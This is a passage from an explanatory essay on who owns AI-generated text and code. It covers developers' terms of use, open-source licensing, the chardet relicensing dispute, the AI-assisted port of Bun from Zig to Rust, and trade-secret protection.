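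If the marketing writer typed only the one-line prompt of version 1, the company gets no copyright, because even a work made for hire needs a human creator. Likewise, if a freelancer signs a contract transferring "all copyright" in a story that has none, the client gets no copyright and can only bring a claim against the freelancer, who may have promised original work.

In the United States, joint authors own a copyright together, and each can generally license the work without the other's permission, as long as they share the profits. But most American courts require each of them to contribute something that copyright could protect. If one friend writes the odd chapters of a novel by hand and the other generates the even ones from short prompts, the second friend probably isn't a joint author. The first owns the odd chapters, and anyone may copy the even ones. The second friend should therefore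 have a written agreement for any share of the royalties.

### What the model's developer gives up

The companies that make the models mostly don't claim to own the output. Under OpenAI's terms, the user owns the output as between the user and OpenAI, and OpenAI assigns the user all its "right, title, and interest, if any". OpenAI's business terms use the same words, but the customer is the company that holds the account, not the employee who types the prompt. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also include "if any", and make the assignment subject to the user's compliance with the terms. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) only promise that Google "won't claim ownership over that content".

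The words "if any" matter because an assignment can only transfer rights that the company already has. If a model's story has no copyright, OpenAI has none to assign, and calling the user the owner means only that OpenAI won't claim the story.

The assignment could still be useful in Britain. If a court there decided that the developer, not the user, had made the arrangements necessary for a computer-generated work, the developer would hold the copyright. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also apply to British users, would pass that copyright to the user. A promise like Google's would be less useful. It could protect the user from a claim by Google, but the user would not hold the copyright and might be unable to sue anybody else.

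None of these terms guarantees that the text will be unique. OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) reserve the right to generate "the same or similar content for others". These provisions matter in practice because models often reuse the same comparisons, such as likening time to a river.

The terms also restrict what users can do with text they supposedly own. OpenAI forbids users to develop competing models with the text or to present it as human-generated when it was not. Someone who passes off a model's story as their own therefore breaches the contract with OpenAI, regardless of what they tell the Copyright Office. The breach has consequences only if OpenAI discovers it and chooses to act. A magazine that bought the story in good faith has not agreed to these terms unless it has its own OpenAI account.

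### What a promise of exclusivity is worth

Contracts can provide some of the protection that copyright would. A magazine can pay for version 1 of the ferry story on condition that the writer gives it to nobody else. If the writer then sells it to a rival, the magazine can sue for breach of contract, even though the story has no copyright. But if a website copies the story from the magazine, the magazine has no contract to enforce against the website.

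The magazine might try to solve this by making readers agree to terms before they see the story. American courts disagree about how far such terms can be enforced. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced the licence on a telephone database against a buyer who had put the listings online, even though copyright might not have covered them after *Feist*. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a similar claim by the lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court considered this equivalent to a copyright claim, and Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics.

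Even under *ProCD*, terms bind only people who accept them. If a subscriber breaks the agreement by posting the story on a public forum, the magazine can sue that subscriber, but anyone who finds the story there can copy it. Contracts therefore work best when the parties are few and know each other, as when a software company delivers a custom program to one client.

### How much code models write

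*AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) collects companies' statements about how much of their code AI generates. Google reported this year that AI generates 75 per cent of its new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024. OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at roughly 80 per cent. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a lower figure of 20 to 30 per cent, but that was in early 2025. All three companies sell coding tools and have a reason to make the numbers sound impressive. The figures also don't show how closely the engineers specified the code or how much they changed it afterwards.

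Guadamuz, a law academic, uses these figures to question the popular belief that nothing made with AI has copyright. Some people on social media now say they will copy AI-generated videos and songs because they believe nobody owns them. He points out that many of these videos contain characters that someone drew by traditional methods and then animated with AI, so copying them could well be infringement.

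He also notes that the belief comes largely from three American disputes, over *Zarya of the Dawn*, Jason Allen's picture and Thaler's picture. He argues that if the belief were right, much of the software industry's output would be in the public domain, even though licences, company valuations and mergers depend on the copyright in it. Either large amounts of software have no protection, or the law has to change, or the existing law already protects more than people think.

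The size of the industry doesn't show which of these is true. Judges may be reluctant to leave so much software unprotected, but the court in *S.O.S. v. Payday* held that merely describing a program did not make someone its author. Guadamuz's point about the three disputes is better supported. *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, also describes the legal questions about generated code as unanswered. In a separate post, the charity stresses that Thaler's case was about an image and that the law treats different kinds of work differently.

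A copyright claim can also rest on the design of a whole program, which the companies' percentages of code don't measure. If engineers planned how a program's parts fit together and wrote a quarter of it themselves, they probably have copyright in that quarter and in the structure. A competitor could still copy many of the individual functions.

### A licence with nothing behind it

A lack of copyright is a particular difficulty for open-source projects because they publish their code and use copyright to set the conditions for using it. A licence is the copyright holder's permission to copy, which can come with conditions. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms, so a company can't distribute an improved version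 and keep the improvements to itself.

The FSFE explains that nobody can impose licence terms on code that has no copyright, because people don't need permission to copy it. A project under the MIT licence loses very little, since it already let people do almost anything with its code, but a copyleft project loses its means of making others share theirs.

Few programs are wholly AI-generated, though. The FSFE compares a program's modules to the AI-generated pictures in *Zarya of the Dawn*. Programmers routinely build on modules they don't own, and they can still be authors of the program that connects those modules. The FSFE therefore advises developers to design a program's structure themselves and use models only to help implement it. It also thinks that when a model fixes bugs in code a person wrote, the result will usually still show that person's work.

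The Software Freedom Conservancy makes a similar point about patches, which are small changes to an existing program. Most people who code with a model use it to change an existing program, and if that program is under a copyleft licence, the patched version has to be as well. This holds as long as the surrounding code is under copyright. Someone who copied only the patch might not be bound by the licence, and after a few years of AI-written patches, there could be a lot of code that people may copy this way.

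The Conservancy recommends putting a copyleft licence on generated code anyway, since courts will need years to settle the question and nothing prevents it. This is a sensible precaution because the licence will already be in place if a court later finds enough human authorship. But if the code has no copyright, the notice describes obligations that readers don't have. The Conservancy's advice on disclosure would reduce this problem. It wants contributors to record which AI system and version they used, and how it helped, in the log for each change, and to archive their prompts as though they were part of the source code.

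Code that has no copyright of its own can also infringe someone else's copyright. The FSFE warns that if a model reproduces a protected program closely enough, the person who distributes the copy is generally liable, even if they didn't know where it came from. An assignment of the model developer's own rights in the output doesn't protect the distributor, because the infringed rights belong to someone else.

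### The chardet dispute

Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text so that a program can display it correctly. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a less restrictive variant of the GPL. According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), that licence kept it out of Python's standard library, and its long-time maintainer, Dan Blanchard, wrote in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could. In March 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite made with Claude, under the MIT licence.

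Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to do this. He argued that the maintainers had worked with the old code for years, so the rewrite wasn't a "clean room" implementation, in which programmers who have never seen the original code write a new version using only a description of what it does. Blanchard replied that a clean room is "a means to an end, not the end itself". He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, and a comparison tool found almost no similarity between the new version and the old ones.

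Blanchard is right that a clean room is a way of proving that nobody copied expression, which is what copyright law forbids. But a low similarity score is weaker proof than he suggests. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also score low, and most people would still consider it derived from the original. He adds that Claude's training data surely included the earlier versions, and that the programmer Simon Willison found that Claude had looked at the LGPL source at one point.

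Those facts show that Claude had the opportunity to copy, but Pilgrim would also have to identify what it copied. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the third version of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to carry the LGPL. Willison (2026) quotes his comment that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one. The release note, which Willison reproduces, describes the new version as a "drop-in replacement", so the names and commands that other programs use to call chardet did survive. Pilgrim would struggle to win on those alone, because in 2021 the Supreme Court held that Google's reuse of a much larger Java programming interface was fair use.

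Meeker notes in *The Chardet Controversy* that Pilgrim's chardet library began as a port, or translation into another programming language, of a detector made by Mozilla. Blanchard said he couldn't change chardet's licence because that original code was under the LGPL. So he accepted that a translation keeps the original's licence when a person makes it, and there is no good reason to treat a model's translation differently. The dispute is over whether version 7.0.0 is a translation or a new program that does the same job.

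If Blanchard's code is a new program, copyright may not protect much of it. Blanchard says he reviewed and iterated on every part but "did not write the code by hand". Under the US Copyright Office's test, he might own little more than the structure, and only if he designed it. This hardly matters to someone who wants to give the code away, but if a company used the same method to turn a copyleft library into a product for sale, its competitors might be free to copy the product.

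Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim went to court, and thought that if it did stand, others would be encouraged to try the same thing. The Software Freedom Conservancy warns that it is too early to conclude that models can be used to strip copyright from code.

### Bun, from Zig to Rust

The owner of a ported program may instead want the old expression to survive. Bun is a widely used program for running and building software written in JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, for about $165,000, and thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand.

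The port went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide.
2. Claude worked out how long each piece of data in the program should stay in memory, which Rust programmers have to make explicit and Zig programmers don't.
3. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.
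4. More copies fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failures until the existing tests passed.

Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original. But when he found a recurring fault, he generally changed the instructions and let Claude redo the work instead of correcting the code himself.

He wanted the Rust version to look like a mechanical translation, and much of what people had written survived. He prints part of one function in both languages. The Rust function has a slightly different name but makes the same checks in the same order, and it keeps a comment about a quirk of TypeScript word for word. The port also reproduced an old off-by-one error. In a lawsuit, that error would be good evidence of copying, like Rural's fictitious listings, although it is hardly expression.

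As with a translated story, the copyright in the human-written Zig covers a good part of the Rust, but it would not cover everything carried over from the Zig. When American courts compare programs, they usually first set aside the elements that efficiency or outside standards dictated. Bun imitates existing tools such as Node.js and npm, which determined many of its features and names.

Some of the surviving expression may not be Bun's either. Sumner started Bun in 2021 by translating part of another program, esbuild, line for line from Go into Zig, without a language model. The function he prints appears to come from that part, so the comment about TypeScript may be older than Bun.

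The port's additions are harder to claim. Claude chose the Rust phrasing and worked out where to put tangled code when Sumner wanted to divide the program into about 100 packages. Sumner designed the process, but the Copyright Office would probably regard most of his instructions as methods or ideas. He could reasonably claim the division into packages if he specified it in enough detail. Someone who copied the whole Rust program would therefore take a great deal of protected expression, but might take none by copying only a memory-cleaning routine that Claude had added.

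The protected part may also shrink. The team plans to gradually revise the code so that it reads less like Zig and more like ordinary Rust. If models make those revisions too, each round could replace some of the remaining human expression with text that has no author.

Ownership is simpler because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner. The user's employer and the model's developer are the same company, so there is no ownership dispute between them. But owning the model gives Anthropic no copyright in the lines that only the model wrote.

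### Keeping the code secret

A company that can't rely on copyright can try to keep its code secret. In the United States, information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because other people don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A trade secret doesn't need a human author, so code that a model wrote entirely by itself can qualify. The protection has no fixed term. An employee who takes the code to a competitor, or a hacker who steals it, can be liable even if the code has no copyright.

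Trade secrecy suits a program that runs on the company's own servers, where customers see only the results. It works less well for a program that customers install, since they can often take it apart to see how it works, and trade secret law generally allows that unless a contract forbids it. It doesn't work for Bun or chardet, whose source code is public, or for the ferry story, which is of no use to a magazine until people read it. Once the owner publishes something, it loses trade secret protection, and withdrawing it later doesn't restore that protection.

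Trade secret law also doesn't stop anyone from independently developing the same thing. This was a modest risk for a large program when writing one took years, but a competitor can now describe the same product to the same model and may get something similar within days.

Finally, the company has to share its code with the model's developer, and the developer's terms affect whether the company is still keeping the code secret. Google says that human reviewers may read prompts and responses from the unpaid version of the Gemini API, and tells users not to submit anything confidential. It doesn't use paying customers' prompts and responses to improve its products. Anthropic may train its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and even then may train on conversations they have rated. An engineer who pastes valuable code into a personal account could therefore weaken the company's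 claim that it took reasonable care to keep the code secret.
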